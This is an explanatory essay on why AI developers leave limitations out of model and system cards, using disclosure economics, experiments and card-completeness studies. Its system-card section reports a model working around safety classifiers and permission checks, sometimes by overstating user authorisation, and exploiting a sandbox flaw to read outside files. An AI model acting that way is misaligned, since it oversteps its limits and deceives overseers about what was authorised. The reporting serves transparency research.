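# Getting AI developers to disclose known limitations in model and system cards

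## What model and system cards are, and what counts as candour

A model card is a structured document, published with an AI model, that states the model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card is a longer report on a deployed AI system, usually issued at launch, covering safety tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Developers write both about their own products, and they know far more about how those products fail than most readers could find out. A card is candid to the extent that it discloses what the developer knows about these failures.

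A "limitation" here is either a condition under which a model fails or becomes unsafe, or a gap in the tests meant to find such conditions. A face detector has a limitation if it loses accuracy in dim light, or if nobody has tested it in dim light.

### The 2019 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the paper is usually dated 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January. It objected that the faults of commercial systems came to light only once the systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such software made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets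 that give performance under different test conditions. Machine learning had no equivalent, so the paper suggested a record of one or two pages.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. None is titled "Limitations", because the template spreads limitations across several sections. Under intended use, the developer lists uses that are out of scope, in terms as concrete as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Under factors, the developer names the conditions likely to change performance, such as skin type or lighting, and the conditions it tested, then explains any difference between the two lists. Under ethical considerations, the developer describes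 possible harms. If it cannot determine who might suffer them or how badly, it says that it considered the harms and that these details remain unknown. The caveats section covers any remaining limitations, including groups missing from the test data.

The proposal includes two example cards, one for a smile detector and one for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The smile detector's test results, broken down by age and gender, show that when it labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong much more often than for other groups. The card's caveats state that the tests did not capture race or skin type. The toxicity classifier's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a problem some users had already noticed, and a later version did better. Mitchell and colleagues thought teams might catch such faults sooner if they had to produce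 a card at every launch.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". It says cards are unlikely to soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommends outside audits and adversarial testing alongside them.

### From model cards to system cards

The template suited a model with one job, such as spotting smiles. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of test results, points out that the 2019 guidance predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. Safety evaluations and risk assessments now make up most of what the leading developers publish.

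In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the system card, under the name "System-Level Transparency", on the ground that risk arises in the whole product and not only in the model. They compare a model to an engine, which needs a chassis and wheels to go anywhere. A chatbot's effect on its users also depends on its filters, its connected tools and the data it can reach. They sort the contents of a system card into four categories: overview and intended use, details of model and data, test results, and limitations and known biases. They consider the limitations perhaps the most useful part for an adopter, who can add a filter or a human check where the system is weak.

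Companies differ in what they publish and what they call it, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for their frontier (most capable) models. Meta has published 22 cards for general readers on systems such as the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve the same purpose, and Google mostly uses the term "model card". Usage is loose even within a company. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a change from "model card" to "system card" on one page.

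### Who writes, approves and reads them

The developer's staff write the card, mostly from their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, and that input from outside testers contributed to its risk judgements and its launch decision. Google (2026) says that the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases. So at both companies, the people who describe a model's faults have the same employer as the people who decide whether to launch it.

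For models far from the frontier, a single developer often writes the card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 cards from 6,392 user accounts on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Model-building tools had apparently generated about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. An internal Hugging Face study had found that users considered the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write.

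Mitchell and colleagues expected a wide readership, from engineers choosing a model to people harmed by one, who might use the card "to pursue remedies". Much of that readership now exists. Customers consult cards before building on a model. Researchers use them as a source of data; the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, cites Google's card, which it calls a system card, for the full benchmark results of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Laws on frontier AI have added regulators to the readership. Anthropic engages its outside testers under a compliance framework that it wrote for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

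Journalists also read cards and notice when one is missing. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking its promises to governments. Google had signed up to a G7 code that commits developers to report publicly on their systems' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The findings in published cards can also become news. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* relayed OpenAI's assessment that the model was its first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

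Courts are another audience, since after an accident a card is a dated record of what the company told its users. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent commentator who goes through each major card section by section, wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect, and he skipped them. Material included for the record makes a card longer without telling an attentive reader much.

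### Anatomy of a current system card

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is for vetted users. The card has an executive summary, eight chapters and an appendix.

| Chapter | What it covers | Example of a limitation, from the card's opening pages |
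|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Training data, usage policy, who ran the tests | Output quality varies by language |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | Catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour | Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", where it had said "very low" |
| Cyber | Hacking ability and the safeguards against its misuse | The safeguards block some harmless requests |
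| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | Undesirable answers to single harmful requests are somewhat more frequent than with recent Claude models |
| Agentic safety | Misuse of the model as an autonomous agent; resistance to instructions hidden in material it reads | A test of influence campaigns gave an "inconclusive" result |
| Alignment assessment | Deception, honesty, cooperation with misuse, ability to evade monitoring | Overall misaligned behaviour is slightly worse than in Claude Opus 5 |
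| Model welfare assessment | The model's stated preferences and apparent distress | The model often notes that training may explain its positive answers |
| Capabilities | Benchmark results in coding, science, professional work and other fields | No specific decline named |

Like the 2019 template, the card has no chapter titled "Limitations". Anthropic reports some limitations as observed behaviour. When monitoring internal use, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside testing partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

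Other entries concern the tests themselves. On the influence-campaign test, a variant of the model without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones) and because the targets were simulated people. Later subsections cover the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, "potential blind spots" of the automated behavioural audit, and the reliability of the alignment assessment as a whole. The card does not list all the limitations in one place.

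Anthropic kept the same section order for its November card, as the section numbers in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), show. OpenAI arranges similar topics differently. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), alignment, monitorability (how well overseers can follow the model's reasoning), and evaluations by two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has separate pages for internal deployment and threat modelling, and its contents list begins with a change log.

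Change logs matter because developers revise cards after publication. Many revisions are trivial, such as Anthropic's correction of mislabelled figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, two days after the model's launch in June. Others change what a reader should conclude. Six days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests and added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", but customers who had read the card on launch day had already made their first decisions without that warning.

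### What counts as candour

Candour means disclosure of the limitations a developer knows of, specific enough for a reader to act on. Several lesser achievements resemble it.

Publishing a card shows little candour by itself, because the card can leave out limitations altogether. Liang and colleagues found that only 17.4% of the cards they studied had a filled-in limitations section. Even a filled-in section may not name any limitations. The "Known Limitations" section of Google DeepMind's (2026) card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots perceive and plan, is a single sentence that refers the reader to the card for another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. A count of completed sections would include it. The other card may well contain true statements about Gemini 3.5 Flash, but a robot maker needs to know how Gemini Robotics ER 2 fails when it is directing a machine.

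A card can state a true limitation and still tell the reader nothing new. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the company's model cards as a source of "essential information", including known limitations. The limitations section of the company's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card begins with the statement that the model may exhibit "general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations". This is boilerplate, wording so general that it would fit almost any model. The same section more usefully states that the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some domains and may stop at January 2025 in others. A customer could act on that, though it would be more useful if the section named the domains.

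The demanding standard is to state the limitations that matter. A developer could accurately describe a dozen specific faults and still omit the one that would have changed a customer's decision. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow operators' instructions to assert things it knows to be false, when it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. A company deploying the model to advise the public can check its own instructions against this finding, which it can't do with the boilerplate about hallucinations.

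Which information matters in a card depends on who is reading it. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of a surveillance system, the operators worry most about the people it misses, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms. They advised reporting every type of error and explaining which ones the developer had put first. That advice works for four error rates but is harder to follow for a general-purpose model with millions of users. Anyone who judges that a card omits something important has to specify for whom it is important.

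A card may omit a failure because the developer knew of it and left it out, or because the developer never looked for it, and readers cannot tell which from the card alone. Suppose the makers of the toxicity classifier had tested it on comments about gay people before launch, seen the poor scores and published nothing. The remedy would have been to change what they stood to gain or lose by disclosing the scores. If they had never run the test, neither a promise of leniency nor a penalty for concealment would have led them to disclose the failure, because they had nothing to conceal. They would have needed a duty to test, or an outsider to do the testing. Deliberate ignorance falls between these cases. A developer declines to run a test because it would have to disclose the result or because the result could be used against it.

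A developer that has not examined something can still be candid by saying so. The 2019 template makes such gaps visible by pairing a list of the conditions that matter with a list of those tested. OpenAI disclosed a gap in the GPT-5 card, noting that it was still working on better benchmarks for conversations about mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The addendum, published that October, gave baseline results. Until then, readers at least knew that the measurements were unfinished.

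Several pressures discourage developers from disclosing limitations. Launch deadlines cut the time for writing and checking a card. A written admission could be used as legal evidence against the company that made it. A developer that admits a fault may also look worse than a competitor that has the same fault and doesn't disclose it.

Organisers of machine-learning conferences have found researchers similarly reluctant to disclose limitations in their papers, and the organisers' methods for addressing this may also work for cards. Reviewer assurance is a promise by reviewers that admitted limitations will not count against the author. Mandatory justification requires a written reason for each answer, including "no" and "not applicable". A checklist is a fixed list of questions, each with a small set of permitted answers.

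## Why a developer would leave out a limitation it knows about

Fewer than one in five of the Hugging Face cards that Liang and colleagues studied had a filled-in limitations section. Economists have shown that, under strict conditions, a seller that knows its product's faults will disclose all of them without any legal duty, because customers assume the worst of a seller that stays silent. They call this unravelling. AI developers and their readers fall short of those conditions in ways that explain much of what is missing from cards.

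### The unravelling argument

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons" describes a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones (lemons). Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and the price falls with it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller could escape this trap by describing the product. In his example, a seller has boxes that each hold up to 100 apples, and it may say as little as it likes about them but may not lie. If a label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a buyer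 should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and prints the true number.

An example with three quality levels shows the steps. Suppose an AI model is worth $90,000 a year to a customer if it has no serious limitation, $60,000 if it has one and $30,000 if it has several (the figures are invented). Customers consider the three levels equally likely. Each developer knows its own model's level.

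| Developers still silent | What customers pay a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Good, middling and poor | 60, the average of all three | The good developer, who gets 90 |
| Middling and poor | 45 | The middling developer, who gets 60 |
| Poor only | 30 | Nobody, since customers have already worked out the truth |

The poor developer ends up with the price it would have got by admitting everything.

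Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but may not misreport any. A salesman can always reveal everything, so he never accepts less than the product is worth. Buyers whose expectations are right on average do not overpay on average. Since no salesman gets less than his product is worth, none can get more either, and concealment gains nothing. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

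Grossman found it remarkable that the result holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never return, since such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead. He also distinguished laws against lying from laws that require particular disclosures. Where unravelling works, a law against lying is enough.

### Where the argument breaks down for AI models

Grossman assumed that anyone could check a disclosure after the sale at no cost, as with the weight of a diamond. He contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. Boilerplate in model cards has the same problem. Customers cannot check some precise statements either. They can rerun a public benchmark, but they cannot verify Anthropic's figure for how often its model worked around safety classifiers during internal use, because Anthropic holds the logs.

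Grossman showed that a warranty can substitute for disclosure when a product's quality is hard to describe, provided that everyone can see when the product breaks down. A rational buyer will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full coverage. This argument does not apply well to language models, because their failures include wrong answers that the customer never notices.

Disclosure also has a cost, which Robert Verrecchia added to the theory in 1983. Suppose that publishing a test result costs each developer in the example 20, in staff time or in information that helps competitors. The good developer still discloses and keeps 70. The middling developer would keep only 40 by disclosing, while customers pay silent developers 45, so it stays silent. Unravelling stops there, and the poor developer sells at 45 instead of 30. If the cost fell below 15, the middling developer would disclose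 and the poor one would sell at 30.

In Verrecchia's model, good news and bad news cost the same to disclose. For AI developers, the cost probably rises with the seriousness of the limitation, because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails is useful to attackers and a written admission can become evidence in court. If so, developers have the most reason to withhold the limitations that readers most need to know about.

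Readers are often unsure what the developer knows. Milgrom's buyers could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He mentioned the case where a buyer cannot tell how much the salesman knows as a promising extension, but did not explore it. Ronald Dye analysed such a case in 1985. If disclosure is again free but only half of all developers have tested their models, three out of every six have nothing to report and stay silent. Of the three that have tested, one has a good result and one a middling result, and both disclose. The third has a poor result and also stays silent, so customers cannot tell it from the untested developers. The three untested models are worth 60 on average and the poor one is worth 30, so customers will pay 52.5 for a model from any of the four silent developers. The developer with the poor result gains 22.5 by staying silent.

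That gain depends on how common testing is. If nine in ten developers ran the test, customers would pay a silent developer only 37.5. A compulsory list of the tests each developer has run would remove the doubt altogether, even without the results, because readers could see which results were missing.

Customers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer only that the unreported facts are no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose a developer has run ten tests, its customers will read three results, and it shows them its best scores of 95, 91 and 88. The customers know that the other seven scores are at most 88, but they cannot tell whether those scores were all 87 or all 20. Few customers will read all of a card of more than 200 pages,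 so what the developer puts in the opening summary matters a good deal.

Both models also assume that all buyers rank quality in the same order, but readers of AI documentation do not. Suppose a card omits how often an AI model refuses requests. A parent who assumes the worst would conclude that it refuses too little, and a security researcher who does the same would conclude that it refuses too much. A developer that stays silent may lose little with either reader.

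Even if disclosure were free and easy to check, unravelling would still require readers to be suspicious when a developer says nothing about a limitation. Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether people are suspicious of missing information.

### Laboratory tests of silence and complexity

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, reduced the theory to a two-player game. The sender sees a secret number from one to five and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more when the guess is accurate, and the sender earns more when it is high. A fully sceptical receiver would guess "one" whenever the sender was silent, so senders would report every number above one.

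Senders in the experiment disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough, and guessed too high when a sender disclosed nothing. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations about the guesses were accurate on average and closely tracked how much they withheld, which suggests that they withheld numbers because they correctly expected to benefit.

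The receivers made their mistakes when they did not get repeated feedback. Readers of model cards are mostly in that position. A customer rarely learns what a missing paragraph would have said, and then usually after an incident.

A later study, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, builds on this design to test a possible remedy. People tend to reason better about a problem when it is presented in a way that helps them consider every contingency. A receiver who sees the sender's choices about several attributes might therefore think harder about why the sender left one out, and a sender who expects this might disclose more. A card template with a separate field for each kind of limitation would rely on the same hypothesis.

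A developer can also disclose a limitation in a form that few readers will understand. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Complex Disclosure* (2022). Senders had to truthfully report a secret number from one to ten, but they chose how complicated to make the report. They could show the number itself or a string of up to 20 numbers that the receiver had to add up in limited time. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time. This worked in their favor because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing complex reports. The statistical analysis suggested two possible reasons for the mistakes. Receivers may not have considered why a sender would choose complexity, or they may have been overconfident in their ability to add up the numbers.

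The senders followed the rules and didn't lie, but receivers still came away misinformed. Similarly, a developer required to report every known limitation could comply and still misinform readers by scattering the limitations across a long document.

A card's length alone is poor evidence of such a motive, though. *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a study of company reports, found that firms with very good news and firms with very bad news both wrote more complex disclosures than firms in between. It also cites a survey of executives in which some finance chiefs admitted that they did not mind "fuzziness" when disclosing bad news. So complexity sometimes hides bad news and sometimes accompanies news that is hard to explain.

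### An experiment with a market for AI

The games above used abstract numbers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, simulated a market for AI systems, some of which had hidden faults. Each of the 330 participants, recruited online, made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. A correct decision earned 30 coins. For each decision, participants could use their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The ten systems were new each time, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

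Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") about 15%. All the good systems had high measured accuracy, but so did a third of the lemons. Those lemons had learned from poor data, a weakness the accuracy score did not reveal. Erlei and colleagues varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw accuracy scores, which the researchers called partial disclosure. A separate group of 30 saw both accuracy and data quality, in the market with nine lemons.

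Partial disclosure, which resembles a card that gives benchmark scores but leaves out the limitations, still helps a rational customer. In the market with six lemons, a system picked at random has a 40% chance of being good and is worth 13.5 coins per decision on average, less than the 16.5 coins that the researchers expected people to earn unaided. Of the ten systems, the four good ones and two of the lemons have high accuracy scores. A system picked from those six has a 67% chance of being good and is worth 19.5 coins on average, so delegating becomes the better choice.

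| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that a high-accuracy system is good | Coins gained per ten decisions from seeing accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 70% | 87.5% | 36.4 |
| Six | 40% | 67% | 23.8 |
| Nine | 10% | 25% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Participants who saw only names chose lemons about as often as if they had picked at random. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Feedback after every decision barely improved their estimates over 30 rounds, which suggests that experience helps customers little when the products keep changing.

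Participants who saw accuracy scores picked lemons much less often in all three markets. This benefit almost entirely offset the effect of doubling the number of lemons from three to six. Yet these participants delegated to AI no more often than those who saw only the systems' names.

Participants in the group with full information could identify a good system with certainty, but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. On average, they each earned 147 fewer coins than they would have by always delegating, a loss of around 20%. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this.

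These results give developers a mixed incentive. A developer with a good model can expect disclosure to win customers from worse competitors, but many people will be unwilling to rely on the model even if the developer discloses everything. A developer whose model scores badly can expect to lose customers as soon as the score appears. The experiment cannot show how developers would respond, because the researchers fixed the prices and decided what each participant saw, and every label was free and true. Erlei and colleagues cite reviews of other markets in which sellers disclose selectively. When nutrition labels are voluntary, for example, makers of better products tend to disclose, while makers of worse ones often do not.

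### A decision rule

Suppose a developer would lose an amount C by disclosing a known limitation. If it withholds the limitation, it loses nothing unless the omission comes to light, which happens with probability p and leads to a loss of L. The expected loss from withholding is therefore p × L, and a developer that looks only at its own expected losses will withhold the limitation whenever C is greater than p × L.

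C includes lost sales, staff time and legal risk, minus whatever the developer would have lost through readers' distrust if it had said nothing. L covers only the extra loss from concealing the limitation. If the model fails and injures someone, the developer may have to pay for the injury whether or not it disclosed the limitation, so L excludes that payment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosure costs $2 million (C), exposure of a withheld limitation costs $30 million (L), and the chance of exposure is 5% (p). Withholding then has an expected cost of $1.5 million, so the developer stays silent. Disclosure becomes cheaper if C is halved to $1 million, or if p doubles to 10%, which raises the expected cost of withholding to $3 million. With the original C and L, the break-even value of p is 2/30, or about 6.7%. Two developers facing the same facts will therefore make opposite decisions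 if one estimates p at 5% and the other at 8%, and neither has much basis for its estimate.

The result would also change if customers became more suspicious of silent developers. If this cost the developer in the example 600,000 dollars in sales, C would fall to 1.4 million and disclosing would be slightly better for the developer than staying silent. Unravelling is the extreme case, in which suspicion is so strong that C falls to zero or below for every developer except the one with the worst model.

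The pressures on developers, and the measures meant to counter them, can be sorted by the quantity they change. One such measure is a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt disclosure.

| Pressure or device | Likely effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| Launch deadline | Raises C, because writing and checking a disclosure takes staff time and may delay the launch |
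| Legal exposure | Raises C if an admission can serve as evidence; raises L if the law punishes concealment |
| Competition | Raises C if customers move to a rival that discloses less; may raise p if rivals test each other's models |
| Publicity | Raises C if the press reports admitted faults; raises L if it reports cover-ups |
| Reviewer assurance | Lowers C, as far as the developer believes the promise |
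| Safe harbour | Lowers C for a developer that discloses; may raise L for one that does not and so loses the shield |
| Mandatory justification | Raises p, because a written reason can be checked; may raise L, because a false reason is worse than a blank |
| Checklist | Raises p, because a skipped question is visible; adds a little to C |
| Outside checks | Raise p |
| Penalties for omission | Raise L |

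Legal exposure and publicity appear on both sides of the comparison, so their overall effect depends on how much they add to each side, which is an empirical question. The table shows why devices may work better together. With C at 2 million and L at 30 million, an outside check that raises p from 5% to 6% does not change the developer's decision, and neither does a promise of leniency that lowers C to 1.7 million. Together they make disclosure the better choice, because 6% of 30 million is 1.8 million, which is more than 1.7 million.

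The rule assumes that everyone at the developer has the same interests, which is a simplification. An employee whose performance review depends on the launch feels C at once, while the loss L may arrive two years later and fall on a different department. That employee may leave a limitation out even when disclosing it would be cheaper for the company.

### Choosing not to test

Before a developer knows about a limitation, it has to decide whether to run the test that would find it. If it never runs the test, it has nothing to disclose or conceal, so it avoids both C and p × L. But it also loses the benefit of finding the fault early, when repair is cheap.

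This example keeps the earlier invented figures and adds three more. The test costs 100,000 dollars, it has a 50% chance of finding a fault, and early knowledge of a fault is worth 1.8 million dollars to the developer. With no duty to disclose, a developer that finds a fault keeps quiet, at an expected cost of 1.5 million dollars, so finding a fault leaves it 300,000 dollars better off. Because the test finds a fault only half the time, the expected gain is 150,000 dollars, or 50,000 after paying for the test, which makes testing just worthwhile.

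If the developer also has a duty to disclose every known limitation, and obeys it, a fault it finds costs $2 million to disclose, for a net loss of $200,000. Half of that, plus the cost of the test, makes the expected loss from testing $200,000 as well, so the developer does better by not testing. The disclosure duty has caused deliberate ignorance. Customers learn nothing about the fault in either case, but without the duty the developer would have known about it and could have repaired it.

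Stronger detection can have the same effect. If p doubles to 10% and there is no duty, the developer would disclose any fault it found, because disclosing would cost 2 million dollars and concealing would cost an expected 3 million. Testing would then lose it the same 200,000 dollars, so it skips the test. An auditor who looks only for concealed results would find none and might conclude that the developer was candid.

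If C falls to 1 million dollars, the developer discloses what it finds, and testing brings an expected gain of 300,000 dollars with or without the duty. In this example, lowering C encourages both testing and disclosure, while raising p or L encourages disclosure but discourages testing. The calculation leaves out the value of a clean result, which the developer could advertise. Under the duty and at the original C, a clean result would have to be worth more than 400,000 dollars to make the test worthwhile again.

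A regulator that relies on penalties therefore has to penalize missing tests as well as missing disclosures. It could require particular tests, or require developers to list what they have not tested, as OpenAI did voluntarily in the GPT-5 card. Getting more developers to test would also make it less profitable to hide poor results. In the earlier example, the developer of a poor model could sell it for 52.5 when half of its competitors had run the test, but for only 37.5 when nine in ten had.

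## How to measure whether a card is candid

Testing whether a promise of leniency or a penalty makes developers more candid requires a way to measure candour. The weakest measure is whether a card's limitations section is filled in. A better one is how specific the section is, and a better one still is whether it agrees with the developer's other documents. The strongest is whether the card disclosed failures that the developer already knew about and outsiders later found. Researchers have mostly used the weaker measures because a program can easily count filled-in sections, while proof of what a developer knew is usually in its private records.

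### Counting filled-in sections

To study model cards, Liang and colleagues examined all 74,970 models listed on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used a program to sort each card's sections by topic. It looked for keywords in the text as well as the headings, because headings don't always describe what follows. For example, figures for carbon emissions may appear under "Model Trained Using AutoTrain". The program could classify about 90% of the sections.

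| Section | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers of popular models fill in every section more often, but even among the top 100 models, most cards have no limitations section. After adjusting for model type, the share of cards with a completed limitations section was also falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a completed training section rose by 0.2. Liang and colleagues interpret this as growing reluctance to discuss limitations, but an influx of casual uploaders or tools that write the training section automatically could produce the same trend.

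A filled-in limitations section may contain little information. Liang and colleagues grouped the sentences in these sections by theme and found limits of the data in 30.1% of the filled-in sections and limits of the model in 27.2%. Even if no section covered both, at most about one card in ten covered either, counting cards without a filled-in section. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the filled-in limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer protects the developer but doesn't tell the reader how the model fails.

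*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a similar rate more recently. It examined machine-readable inventories of about 98,000 Hugging Face models, and 16.7% had technical limitations recorded. None had a stated intended use, which is hard to believe. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The software that compiled the inventories probably missed such material, so a low rate can reflect the counting tool as well as the developers.

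Counting what a card discloses is less informative now that language models can draft the card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes MCGenie, a tool that drafts a card from a model's repository files and papers. About 54% of its cards contained no factual errors, and the rest typically had one faulty section. But a tool that works from published sources can only repeat what the developer has already disclosed, so a limitations section it writes isn't evidence that the developer was willing to admit anything new. Language models can also do the counting. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used them to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, and found some of the largest gaps in documentation of deception, hallucinations and child safety.

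A dataset card can have every section filled in and still say little about limitations. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed all 7,433 non-empty dataset cards on Hugging Face as of March 2023. Hugging Face's template has five sections, one of which, "Considerations for Using the Data", covers social impact, biases and other limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Yet "Considerations for Using the Data" made up only 2.1% of the text in the popular cards, while the description and structure of the data took up almost 70%.

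### What happened when researchers added cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a detailed card changes how many people use a model. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they drew 92 models at random from the same pool and did not change their cards.

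The analysis used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's weekly downloads, divided by its own average before the new cards went up. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the rest, and P is 1 for the three weeks after the upload and 0 for the three weeks before. The coefficient β₂ captures any change that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic, so β₃ estimates the effect of adding a card.

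In the later batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the earlier batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for those without. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday.

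A study with a comparison group supports a causal claim better than the correlation between good cards and popular models does. But one positive result from 16 models and one null result from 26 are weak evidence that cards raise downloads, and Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

The experiment provides even less evidence about candour. The new cards added descriptions, instructions and limitations together, so we can't isolate the effect of the limitations. Instructions may have mattered more. Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from its card, and when they deleted the usage section, the predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. The models' developers also didn't write the new cards, so the experiment could not show what happens when a developer admits something only it knew. For the decision rule, this leaves open whether a developer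 gains or loses customers by including an honest limitations section.

### Scoring how specific a disclosure is

Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, published in October, offer a scale that separates vague statements from useful ones. They audited 26 code-writing models from ten publishers for what they call ethical sourcing, which covers 20 topics such as consent, pay, energy use and emissions. A language model read each document and answered five questions about each topic:

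1. Does the document mention the topic at all?
2. Does it go beyond asserting that the developer considered the topic?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
4. Could someone outside the company identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it give something checkable, such as a link or a figure?

The score is the number of consecutive "yes" answers, starting from the first question. A statement that a developer thought about fair pay would score 1. The technical paper for the StarCoder model scores 5 on pay because it gives an hourly rate of $7.30. The score measures only disclosure, so a higher or lower rate would have scored the same. To check the language model's scoring, two researchers rated a sample of 230 document-topic pairs. After weighting for how they drew the sample, their scores matched the language model's exactly 76% of the time.

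The model cards averaged 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the scores were zero. When Xu and colleagues added the papers, dataset cards and other documents that the model cards referred to, the average rose to 2.82 and the share of zeros fell to 34%. None of the 26 cards had Hugging Face's standard field for carbon emissions, though several of the technical papers gave figures. So auditors who read only the cards will judge some developers secretive about information they have published elsewhere, but customers who read only the cards will still miss that information.

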